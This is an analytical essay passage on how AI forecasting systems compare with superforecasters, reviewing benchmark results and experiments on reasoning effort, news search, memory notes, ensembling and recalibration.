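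The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 also holds for forecasting. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led on ForecastBench's market questions, where it could copy the market price, but o3 led on the dataset questions, which had no market price to copy. Better text prediction was therefore not enough to win on the questions that tested the models' own forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar pattern more broadly. The best score on its capability index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time that reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

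This is evidence against the narrowest form of the compute view, in which bigger pretraining runs are enough by themselves. It is much weaker evidence for the methods view. Nobody trained o3 specifically to forecast, and a hobbyist with a forecasting bot benefits from general algorithmic progress just by switching to the next model. Reasoning models also fall under the compute view as defined here.

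Some apparent algorithmic progress may also be due to compute used elsewhere. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues left such models out for this reason. Finding better algorithms also takes compute for many experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of chips could therefore slow forecasting progress even if final training runs stayed the same size.

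### The July 2026 parity result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's was the best of them and the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The Institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If DeepMind's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about one time in seven. That is too often to conclude that the system is worse, but it doesn't establish that the two are equal, because a test based on few questions often misses real differences. Dominus counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, and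 these carry as much weight in their overall score as 521 resolved dataset forecasts.

Both Cassi and xAI had described their systems in January, when they were tied for second place behind the superforecasters. xAI gave its newest model, Grok 4.20, standard search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi ran the older o3 and GPT-5 in a multi-step pipeline. So a newer model with a simple procedure did about as well as older models with an elaborate one, which is roughly consistent with Alexander's estimate that specialised systems have a six-month lead. Nobody ran Grok 4.20 in Cassi's pipeline, so it is unknown whether combining a newer model with an elaborate procedure would improve accuracy further.

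Cassi had moved ahead by July. The Institute says the system's architecture was similar but that Cassi had improved how it gathers and organises information and had integrated better data sources. The announcement doesn't list the models Cassi was using by then, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the pipeline.

Besides objecting to the fixed human baseline, Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment adds that an average of about eight people answered each question, while even its basic commissions use at least 16. The complaint about working alone is overstated. Karger and colleagues report that the 39 superforecasters had nine days, and that about halfway through they moved to a group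 stage where they could read each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question.

Another objection is that the comparison may understate AI performance. A reader of Bastani and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the human score comes from a crowd's median forecast, which usually beats most of the crowd's members, while many of the AI entries were single models. An AI system could therefore have been better than a typical superforecaster well before July 2026. The objection matters less for Cassi and xAI, which combine several forecasts themselves.

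The evidence is stronger, though less impressive, for dataset questions. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only these questions. The top three came from Torchcast, which combines its own trained models with commercial ones. Early rankings can fall. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one did in April. The question templates and data sources are also public, so developers can now prepare for them in a way that the superforecasters could not in 2024.

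The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions. No results had appeared by early December. A new round would remove the need to compare people and machines on different questions two years apart, which is the weakest part of the parity claim.

### Copying the market price

Tournament entrants can see a market price, so Good Judgment objected in July that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were making their own forecasts or "aggregating market prices with extra steps". Dominus checked much of this in August, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions.

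The method relies on how ForecastBench scores these questions. It subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, using the market price on the day forecasts are due. Submitting exactly that price would score zero, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The price in the prompt is about ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 compared with 0.0767. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who just repeated this older price would have a Brier Index of about 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than repeating the older price would.

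ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Dominus found that they typically scored 51.5 without the price, close to what always answering 50% would score, and 68.1 with it. The price therefore accounted for nearly all of their apparent skill. Even with it, the models scored lower than they would have by repeating the price unchanged.

Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison is harder than it sounds because it uses the market price on the due date, which no forecaster was given in its prompt. Without the correction, Cassi beat the market (p = 0.004), as did the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus considers the uncorrected values fair for these two because other people had already singled them out.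 That reasoning is sound for the superforecasters, who were always going to be the comparison group, but less convincing for Cassi. Cassi attracted attention by topping a long list on much the same data, and the top entry on such a list has usually benefited from luck as well as skill.

Still, copying market prices can't fully explain Cassi's result, because an entry that only repeated the price would score more than five index points lower. In April the best AI entrant scored 75.8 on market questions, just below the 76.3 that the due-date price would have earned. In August Cassi scored more than four points above what the due-date price would have earned. It is also sensible for a forecaster to start from the price and try to improve on it. The human forecasters saw market prices too, and one superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right".

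But the market price clearly helps. In January, Cassi's system compared its finished forecast with the market's and had a model reconsider any large disagreement. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved its score by nearly 0.01 Brier points. At a rate of 0.016 points a year, that equals about seven months of progress, but the step can't be used on questions without a market.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. For one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Interest-rate markets are unusually well informed, so matching them is respectable, but Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten these markets.

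Market prices make it harder to measure how compute affects forecasting because they hide differences between models. A better model and a worse one will get similar scores if both rely on the same price, and a system that uses the price well can beat a better model that ignores it. The no-tools leaderboard avoids this, but the Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard. Unless the Institute keeps publishing scores for models that aren't given market prices, the scores of FutureEval's fixed-prompt bots will become the main public record of how fast the models themselves are improving.

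## Experiments that give the same model more reasoning

Trends in scores mix the effects of training compute, better algorithms, search tools and longer reasoning. To isolate the effect of longer reasoning, researchers can run one model on the same questions and change only its reasoning effort.

Early experiments compared a "zero-shot" prompt, which asked for a probability straight away, with a "scratchpad" prompt, which told the model to write out its considerations first. Karger and colleagues used both on ForecastBench in 2024. These comparisons are a poor guide to current models, because developers now train models to reason at length before they answer.

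### Eight models at two settings

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard setting and one with more reasoning, using the same prompt and live questions for both. The version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026). The models came from five companies, so the result isn't peculiar to one developer's training methods.

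GPT-5.1 had a peer score of 11.3 with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without it, measured against Metaculus's other fixed-prompt bots. The gap was smaller for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (8.9 against 6.2) and GPT-5.2 (8.6 against 6.5). Models usually improve by 0.9 points a month, so the three gaps equal roughly 7.5, 3 and 2.5 months of progress. The GPT-5.1 gap is probably partly due to luck, since the high-effort bot came first among 65.

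Metaculus used a sign test to check whether eight wins out of eight could be chance. If extra reasoning made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all eight favouring more reasoning would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, which is the reported one-sided p-value of 0.004. The test ignores the size of each win, so a lead of 0.1 points would count as much as GPT-5.1's lead of nearly 7.

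It also assumes that the eight tosses were independent, but they weren't, because every bot answered the same questions. If longer reasoning only made models more confident, for example, it would help all eight in a season with few surprises and hurt all eight in a season with many. If the eight pairs were worth only four independent ones, the chance of more reasoning winning every pair by luck would be 1 in 16, or about 0.06. The result is still good evidence that more reasoning helped that season, but 0.004 overstates the evidence that it would help in the next one.

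These bots get a news summary before they start reasoning and can't get more news later. Any gain from longer reasoning therefore had to come from better use of the news they already had, which in the theory above means a smaller judgment error.

One entry on the same leaderboard suggests that a better prompt can provide some of the same improvement as more reasoning. GPT-4.1, an older model without a separate reasoning stage, scored 6.8 with an optimised prompt, slightly above GPT-5.2 at its standard setting. But GPT-4.1's 95% interval ran from 3.1 to 10.6, so the ranking could easily be luck.

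### FutureSim

The Metaculus test has only two reasoning settings per model, so it can't show at what point more reasoning stops helping. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 at five settings, from no reasoning to "xhigh".

FutureSim is a backtest that replays the news one day at a time. Its 330 questions have open-ended answers, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. A program wrote the questions from Al Jazeera articles, and all resolved between January 1 and March 28, 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The replay starts on December 24, 2025. Each day the model can search the news up to that date, make or revise any forecasts, and then move on to the next day. When a question resolves, the model sees the answer and its score.

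Goel and colleagues guarded against leakage more carefully than usual. The model can search only an archive of 7.36 million articles saved at known dates, not the live web. They had tried an ordinary search service, Brave, with a date limit, but a search limited to January 30 returned a page dated January 9 that listed the medallists of an Olympic ski race held in February. They also dropped questions whose answers someone could have worked out before January, and ended up with 330 questions from more than 10,000 articles.

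For each question the model can name up to five possible answers and give each a probability. Goel and colleagues report accuracy, which is the share of questions where the model's most likely answer was right, and a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

Brier skill score = 1 − Σ(p − y)²,

where p is the probability given to an answer and y is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it wasn't. The sum includes the right answer even if the model never named it. A perfect forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. For example, a forecast for the Super Bowl that gave the winning Seattle Seahawks 55%, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10% would score 0.725.

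GPT 5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort rose to "high", but did not improve further at "xhigh". At "xhigh", its top answer was right on 24.8% of the questions, the best result of any model tested. The Brier skill score showed a similar pattern, with the biggest gain between no reasoning and some reasoning. Without reasoning, the skill score was far below zero, although accuracy fell much less.

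A little algebra shows how that can happen. Suppose a model names one answer per question, gives it probability p, and is right a share a of the time. It scores 2p − p² when it is right and −p² when it is wrong, which averages to

2ap − p².

If the model is right 20% of the time, its average score is 0.04 when it assigns its answers a probability of 20%, −0.12 when it assigns 60%, and −0.45 when it assigns 90%. The average is negative when the assigned probability is more than twice the share of answers that are right.

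Without reasoning, GPT 5.5 could still often pick a likely answer, but it was much too confident in its picks. This suggests that reasoning helps in large part by letting a model judge how much to trust an answer. Goel and colleagues found that models spend many tokens (the word fragments they write) on choosing the probability, which supports this interpretation. If it is right, some of the benefit should be available with less compute, because a formula fitted to past errors can correct a model that is always too confident.

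Reasoning didn't eliminate the overconfidence, though. Even at maximum effort, GPT 5.5 gave its top answer a probability of at least 50% in 27.4% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

### Where more reasoning helped less

A tightly organised procedure can make a model less dependent on long reasoning. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two agents built on GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort, using 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved in May 2026. The plain agent, which searched and reasoned in a loop before giving a probability, did much worse at low effort.

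Their structured agent, AuditForecast, starts with a formula if it can find a suitable one, such as one for the chance that a share with a given volatility will close above a certain price. It then looks for developments that the formula leaves out and multiplies the odds by a number for each. A starting probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. If one development multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another by 0.8, the odds become 3.6 to 7, or a probability of 34%. This agent beat the plain one at all three settings, and its accuracy changed comparatively little at low effort.

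The plain agent may therefore have used some of its extra reasoning to work out a procedure that a developer can supply. That favours the methods view, at least for questions that suit the procedure. In a larger test at medium effort, the structured agent lowered the Brier score on Polymarket's cryptocurrency questions from 0.160 to 0.126, but only from 0.254 to 0.252 on its sports questions. The gains extend beyond finance, as the agent also did much better on entertainment questions from another market, Kalshi.

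More reasoning helps less when the model lacks the facts. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Like forecasts, these questions require a numerical estimate under uncertainty. The models answered without search, and across all nine there was no significant trend in accuracy as reasoning effort increased.

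That average hides differences between models. The table gives the median percentage error for seven of them.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.5 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.8 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
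| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.4 |

All three OpenAI models improved with each increase in reasoning effort, while the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed or got slightly worse. The table leaves out DeepSeek's reasoning model and Gemini 3 Pro because they skipped many more questions at low effort. DeepSeek's model gave no valid answer to 88.8% of questions at that setting, usually because it reached its 2,000-token limit first. The questions it did answer tended to be easy, which inflated its low-effort score and distorts the pooled result.

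Claude Opus 4.5 at low effort was far more accurate than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at high effort. Longer reasoning could not make up for Haiku's gaps in knowledge. Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from more reasoning in this test, but it did benefit in Metaculus's tournament, where it had a news summary to work from. This may be because reasoning mostly helps a model weigh evidence it already has, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

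Hobor and colleagues also asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. More reasoning effort didn't significantly improve this. Reasoning greatly improved calibration in FutureSim, but the biggest gain there came from going from no reasoning to some, and Hobor and colleagues' lowest setting already included some. They cite an earlier benchmark of numerical estimates, OpenEstimate, in which changing the reasoning effort of six leading models made little difference.

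Another study provides only weak evidence that extra reasoning makes calibration worse. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions and drew that conclusion mainly because GPT-5.2, at its "xhigh" setting, had the worst calibration of the five. Nel didn't run GPT-5.2 at a lower setting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

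The data also seem to have a problem. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer was Yes. GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but put the probability of Yes below 50% only once. It was most likely reporting confidence in its own answer, so a correct No given with high confidence was recorded as a confident, wrong Yes. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best calibration, answered No 191 times and put the probability of Yes below 50% on 177 questions, so it evidently followed the instruction. Nel's calibration ranking may mostly show which models gave the probability the prompt asked for.

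### More searching and the plateau

In FutureSim, higher effort also changes how much the model searches. GPT 5.5 made many more tool calls at high effort than at lower settings, and those calls include news searches. The rise in accuracy could come from reasoning better about the same articles, finding more articles, or both. Cao and colleagues' plain agent has the same problem. One way to separate the two effects is to give the low-effort model the articles that the high-effort model found. If it did as well as the high-effort model, the gain came from searching.

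Metaculus's fixed-prompt bots can't search further, but more reasoning still helped them. Extra searching therefore can't fully explain why more effort helps, though it may account for much of the accuracy gain in FutureSim.

GPT 5.5 had not got everything it could out of the news when its results levelled off between "high" and "xhigh". The same model was right more often when Goel and colleagues asked it about each question separately, one day before the answer was known. The limit was therefore due at least partly to how the model handled a three-month task with hundreds of open questions, and a better procedure or a better model might raise it.

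A plateau for one model also doesn't show that its successor will level off at the same point. High reasoning effort made OpenAI's o3 worse on Metaculus's questions in 2025, but a year later it made the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 better. Different questions and luck may explain part of that change, but developers also keep training models to make better use of long reasoning. Effort settings aren't directly comparable, since each developer decides what "high" means for each model. People using today's models can benefit from turning up the effort only once. Further gains from longer reasoning would have to come from new models that can use the extra length.

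## Experiments with search, memory and updating on news

Searching the news can reduce the remaining uncertainty, but only if the model finds the relevant articles and changes its forecast by the right amount.

### How an agent searches

One question in FutureSim is who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. An agent might start by splitting it into smaller questions, such as when the election is, who is leading and whether the winner will need a coalition. It searches for one of these, looks through the short extracts returned and opens the articles that seem useful. It bases the next query on what it has read. If an article mentions a likely coalition partner, for example, the agent can search for what that party has said. It stops when further reading no longer changes its estimate, or when it reaches a limit on time or steps.

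*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system. Each search returns up to ten extracts, and the system saves the full pages to files. The agent chooses which files to read, and a cheaper model summarises them so that long pages don't crowd out other information the agent needs. The agent can take at most ten steps.

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much search helps. Six models answered questions that had already resolved, with a simulated date halfway through each question's life. Questions that opened before a model's knowledge cutoff were left out. From memory alone, the models picked the right answer 58.7% of the time. With an archive of articles from before the simulated date, they got 68.8%. When the models had to map out causes and effects without search, they got 56.6%, so the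 added structure did not make up for the missing news. Adding the causal maps to search lowered accuracy to 64.4%.

In FutureSim, Goel and colleagues asked GPT 5.5 each question separately, one day before the answer was known. When the model could search freely, its top answer was right 31.2% of the time, about twice as often as when it got only the results of a single search with the question's title as the query.

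This doesn't show that choosing each query based on the last one caused the improvement, because the model also read much more when it searched freely. FutureSim's search tool returns only five short passages at a time, so a single query gives the model very little information. A better test would compare free searching with a large batch of queries written in advance.

### Forecasts that change day by day

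Goel and colleagues also ran GPT 5.5 through the full simulation, both with and without new articles after the first day.

| How GPT 5.5 forecast | Top answer right | Questions out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation, no new articles | 17.9% | about 59 |
| Full simulation, new articles every day | 24.8% | about 82 |
| Each question separately, one day before resolution | 31.2% | about 103 |

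New articles therefore led to about 23 more correct answers. Without them, the model kept revising its forecasts using the same evidence and became more and more confident, until its Brier skill score fell below zero, meaning its forecasts were less accurate than the baseline.

The gap between 24.8% and 31.2% amounts to about 21 questions. In the simulation, GPT 5.5 could search the same archive on the day before each question resolved, so it had access to the information it needed to reach 31.2%. Goel and colleagues conclude that the model updated its forecasts inefficiently. It may have stuck too closely to its earlier forecasts, or failed to return to some questions in time.

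Limited effort per question could also explain part of the gap. GPT 5.5 took about 3,700 turns in one run of the simulation, or roughly eleven per question over up to three months. When it got each question separately, it could focus on that question alone. If limited effort is the main reason for the gap, more computation would close it without a new method of updating.

The separate forecasts were also no better by Brier skill score. Asking each question separately made GPT 5.5's top answer right more often, but it did not help the model judge how sure to be. The formula from the previous section, 2ap − p², shows how accuracy can rise without improving the score. A model that is right 24.8% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 30% scores about 0.06, and so does one that is right 31.2% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 51%.

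Chi and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared the articles cited by the models that could search with the evidence that proved relevant once the outcome was known. Among the sources cited, 63.7% were relevant for correct forecasts and 61.5% for wrong ones. Since the wrong forecasts also had mostly good sources, much of the error must arise after the search.

### Starting from bad forecasts

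To compare how well different models update, Goel and colleagues started five agents from the first-day forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on these by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen barely improved at all. By the end of March, none had reached a Brier skill score of zero, which is what an agent gets for making no forecasts.

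The agents could have avoided this failure without any news. They could see that their resolved forecasts were scoring below zero, and cutting every probability to almost nothing on the first day would have brought their scores close to zero.

But the instructions probably made the agents keep their old forecasts more often than they otherwise would have. Goel and colleagues ran this experiment in their own scaffold, whose prompt tells agents not to forecast a question again from scratch unless they find specific new evidence. An agent that followed this instruction would leave a bad forecast in place whenever it found no such evidence. On the 46 questions that every agent revised at least once, scores rose quickly, though these questions probably had unusually clear news. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents fail to revisit bad forecasts than that they revise them badly.

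Small models can also go wrong when they do revise their forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave small versions of DeepSeek's R1 either the latest news update on a question or every update so far, in order. The full history did not consistently help, and it often made some of the models worse at moving their forecasts in the right direction. These models are far weaker than those in FutureSim, so the result is only weak evidence about whether frontier models have the same problem.

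### Murphy's belief state

Murphy's system tries to improve updating by making the model keep a written "belief state", which contains a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Each time the model chooses its next search, it also has to rewrite the belief state and explain why the probability changed. The earlier search results stay in the model's context alongside this running summary.

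Murphy gives the example of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. In one run, the estimate changed as follows:

| Step | What the model did or found | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No information | 50% |
| 1 | Considered that attempts to rename places usually fail | 5% |
| 2 | Found that President Trump had signed an order and Google Maps had changed its label | 65% |
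| 3–8 | Searched without finding anything decisive | 65% |
| 9 | Found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images | 65% |
| 10 | Concluded that such sites take years to update, and submitted | 28% |

The name did not appear in time. The other four runs missed the point about fixed images, and the average of all five was 57%. The example also shows a weakness of the method. According to Murphy, the model had already seen the signs that the maps were fixed images, but it considered them only when it had to submit.

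Despite the word "Bayesian" in the original title, which a later version dropped, the model doesn't calculate its updates with Bayes' rule. Murphy tested a version that did. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the answer were Yes, and again if it were No. The odds then changed by the factor

[(Yes rating + 0.5) / (No rating + 0.5)]^α.

When α = 1, an article with ratings of 8 and 4 raises a forecast of 50% to 65%. News articles often repeat one another, so counting each one in full would exaggerate the evidence. Setting α below 1 corrects for this. At α = 0.35, the same article raises the forecast only to 56%.

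Murphy replayed the same search results for 80 questions with both kinds of updating. The model's own updates had a Brier Index of 70.4 (a Brier score of about 0.088), compared with 65.7 (about 0.117) for the best version of the formula and 63.1 (about 0.136) for never moving from the starting estimate. The formula did worse than the model even though Murphy chose α to suit the same 80 questions. Flash is a fairly weak model, and better ratings might have helped, but the result suggests that a mathematically correct rule is not much use when its inputs are rough guesses.

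### What Murphy's ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. Murphy ran ablations on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and hiding the market prices. The table gives the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Version | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.1 | 61.8 | 69.4 |
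| No belief state | 74.6 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| Five searches at once, then a forecast | 78.7 | 51.9 | 65.3 |
| No search | 68.7 | 61.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash instead of Pro | 73.2 | 61.0 | 67.1 |

Removing the belief state worsened the score by 3.0 points, slightly more than switching to the weaker Flash model did. By this measure, improving the procedure helped about as much as using a stronger model. Cutting the model's thinking budget to medium made no significant difference, which fits the earlier finding that a well-organised procedure makes a model less dependent on long reasoning.

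The version that ran five searches at once is close to the comparison that FutureSim lacked. Murphy reports that it did 3.8 points worse overall than the full system, but all of the loss came from dataset questions, where searching hardly mattered. It scored 51.9 on those, far below the version with no search, so losing the chance to revise queries probably wasn't the cause. On market questions, where search mattered most, it did slightly better than the full system, though the difference could be luck. These results are weak evidence for agentic search. Five queries may be enough for a yes-or-no question that a prediction market already covers, but FutureSim's questions are open-ended, so the model has to work out who or what to search for.

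With market prices and recalibration added, Murphy's system scored 73.8, compared with 70.8 for Cassi's entry on the same questions. Some of that lead probably comes from the model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the models Cassi was using. Cassi also had to forecast before the events, whereas Murphy's test was a backtest. Another model checked the search results for leakage and flagged 1.5% of those the agent saw, but in one of the two question sets, the flagged results affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. Any leakage would make search look more useful than it is.

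A later version of the paper repeated the belief-state ablation with two other models. The belief state added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 did 0.4 points worse with it. Some models may already track the evidence well enough without being told to.

### Notes that carry over

A belief state lasts for only one forecast, so an agent that follows hundreds of questions for months also needs a way to remember what it has read and learned. When Goel and colleagues stopped three models from writing and reading notes in FutureSim, all three forecast worse.

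The experiment's design partly guarantees that result, because the scaffold clears the agent's context every day. Without notes, the agent has its old probabilities but no record of the reasons for them. The experiment shows that an agent needs some kind of record, but not which kind. Notes can also cause overconfidence, because some models treated their own earlier explanations as established facts. Memory can therefore make an agent more likely to stick to its old forecasts.

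In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Milkyway, an agent that returns to the same open question each day and compares its latest attempt with earlier ones. It then writes itself short instructions about what to track, where to look for evidence and when to stay uncertain. It is not allowed to store answers or raw facts. Wei and colleagues compared Milkyway with agents that kept free-form notes or no notes, under the same search limits, and measured how much each improved between four days and one day before resolution.

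| Model and question set | Questions | No notes | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, May 5 | 35 | +0.9 | +6.0 | +14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, May 6 | 28 | +7.8 | +7.8 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, May 6 | 28 | +3.7 | not tested | +13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, May 6 | 28 | +4.5 | not tested | +15.5 |

Structured notes helped the most in all four rows, but the rows are less independent than they look, because three of them use the same 28 questions. Measuring improvement also rewards an agent for an unlucky first attempt. On one question about migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, the agent with structured notes first answered 35.2 because it had read the wrong statistic. The right answer was 4.48. It then used its notes to find the right page, which corrected a research mistake rather than a mistake in weighing evidence. It finished at 5.24, while the agents without structured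 notes ended at about 27.

Agents can also keep notes on lessons from resolved questions to use on new ones. In *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviews each question after it resolves, using evidence published later. A model compares this review with the original forecast and revises a set of notes for that type of question. For app-store rankings, for example, the notes might include advice to check recent changes in rank and not to rely on a brand's fame.

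Chang and colleagues tested this on two sets of forecasting questions with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gave the best average Brier score and calibration in all four combinations of model and question set, ahead of several general-purpose memory systems. Updating the notes every week worked better than writing them once. But both models are small and fairly old, and a stronger model may already know most of what such notes contain. *ForeDreamer* (2026) combines both kinds of memory. One agent searches and forecasts, another organises the evidence on the current question, and a separate store holds lessons from past forecasts.

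### Changing the model instead of its notes

Taking notes doesn't change the model. Goel and colleagues suggest two ways for a model to keep learning during a simulation like FutureSim, but they have tested neither there. One is to continue training it on each day's news. This might help it notice connections that a search would miss, since an agent can search only for what it thinks to look for. The other is to adjust the model's weights, the numbers set during training, whenever a question resolves.

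The second idea would need many more questions than FutureSim has. Only 122 of its questions resolved in January, and they covered subjects from wars to ski races. In the earlier budget example, telling a good forecaster from a worse one took about 150 similar questions. Goel and colleagues expect that training may need more data before it beats keeping notes. More questions could come from the method in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), in which a model writes up to three forecasting questions from each dated news article.

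Researchers, including Turtel and colleagues, have trained models on large sets of resolved questions before using them. Better results from this training don't show that continually updating a model while it forecasts would work, since the model could learn the wrong lesson from a few surprising outcomes in one week.

### Whether stronger models will do this unaided

Defenders of the compute view can argue that all these designs make up for weaknesses that will disappear. Searching, keeping notes and changing one's mind are useful for many tasks besides forecasting, so developers have good reason to train models to do them well. In early FutureSim runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and skipped through the rest without updating them. Goel and colleagues had to add prompts telling the models to update. GPT 5.5 beat every other model while running in Codex, OpenAI's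 ordinary coding tool. The forecasting scaffold made a bigger difference to weaker models such as Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1, which improved during the simulation only when they used it.

Murphy's result for GPT-5.4 fits this argument, but three models are too few to show a trend. The belief state helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more than the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. Murphy also developed the system mostly with Gemini, so its prompts may suit GPT-5.4 less well. In the experiment with bad starting forecasts, GPT 5.5 recovered no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, although it was a much better forecaster overall.

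GPT-5.4 also gained a lot from other scaffolds. On a week of questions from FutureX, a live forecasting test, Wei and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 44.1 with ordinary search and 60.9 in the Milkyway scaffold. Even the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 54.7 in Milkyway, well above GPT-5.4 with ordinary search. But GPT-5.4 also reached 57.6 in MiroFlow, a general-purpose research agent, so most of the improvement did not require a design specific to forecasting. Developers are most likely to build general research skills of this kind into their next models.

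## Experiments with combining and recalibrating forecasts

After a system has searched and reasoned, it can still improve its answer by making several forecasts and averaging them, having another model look into why they disagree, and adjusting the final probability with a formula. Researchers at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, built a system that does all three in that order. Their paper, *AIA Forecaster*, gives scores for each step.

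### From ten forecasts to one

The system gives the same question to ten agents, all running OpenAI's o3. Each agent runs its own search and writes a forecast with its reasons. The forecasts vary a lot, because an agent may miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate. Averaging the ten forecasts removes some of this variation.

A supervisor model then reads all ten sets of reasons, lists the points of disagreement and runs its own searches to settle them. It might look up a base rate or check a claim that only one agent made. It then writes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average. Finally, a formula moves the probability further from 50%.

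The table gives Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. This is a different selection from the 200 questions described earlier, on which the superforecasters scored 0.096.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| After the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, after recalibration | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

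The supervisor helped only when it could search. A supervisor that just read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, and one that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191, both worse than the plain average. The researchers found that models gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. Without search, the supervisor could not check whether such a forecast reflected an insight or a mistake.

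Even the searching supervisor's gain of 0.0015 is uncertain. The paper reports two scores for a single agent's forecast, 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, so chance differences between runs can be as large as the gain. In the comparison of recalibration methods, recalibration also lowers the plain average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, the same score as the full system, so the supervisor may add little after recalibration.

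### Recalibration

The formula is a simple form of Platt scaling. For a forecast p, the adjusted forecast is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

Forecasts stay the same when a = 1, move away from 50% when a is larger, and move towards 50% when it is smaller. The Bridgewater researchers used a = √3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in a 2022 theoretical paper, so they avoided fitting the value to the test questions.

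A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising the odds to the power of 1.73 gives about 4.3, so the adjusted forecast is 4.3/5.3, or 81%. The same adjustment turns 30% into 19% and leaves 50% unchanged. For the 70% forecast, the Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens and rises from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. The adjustment therefore improves the score on average only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

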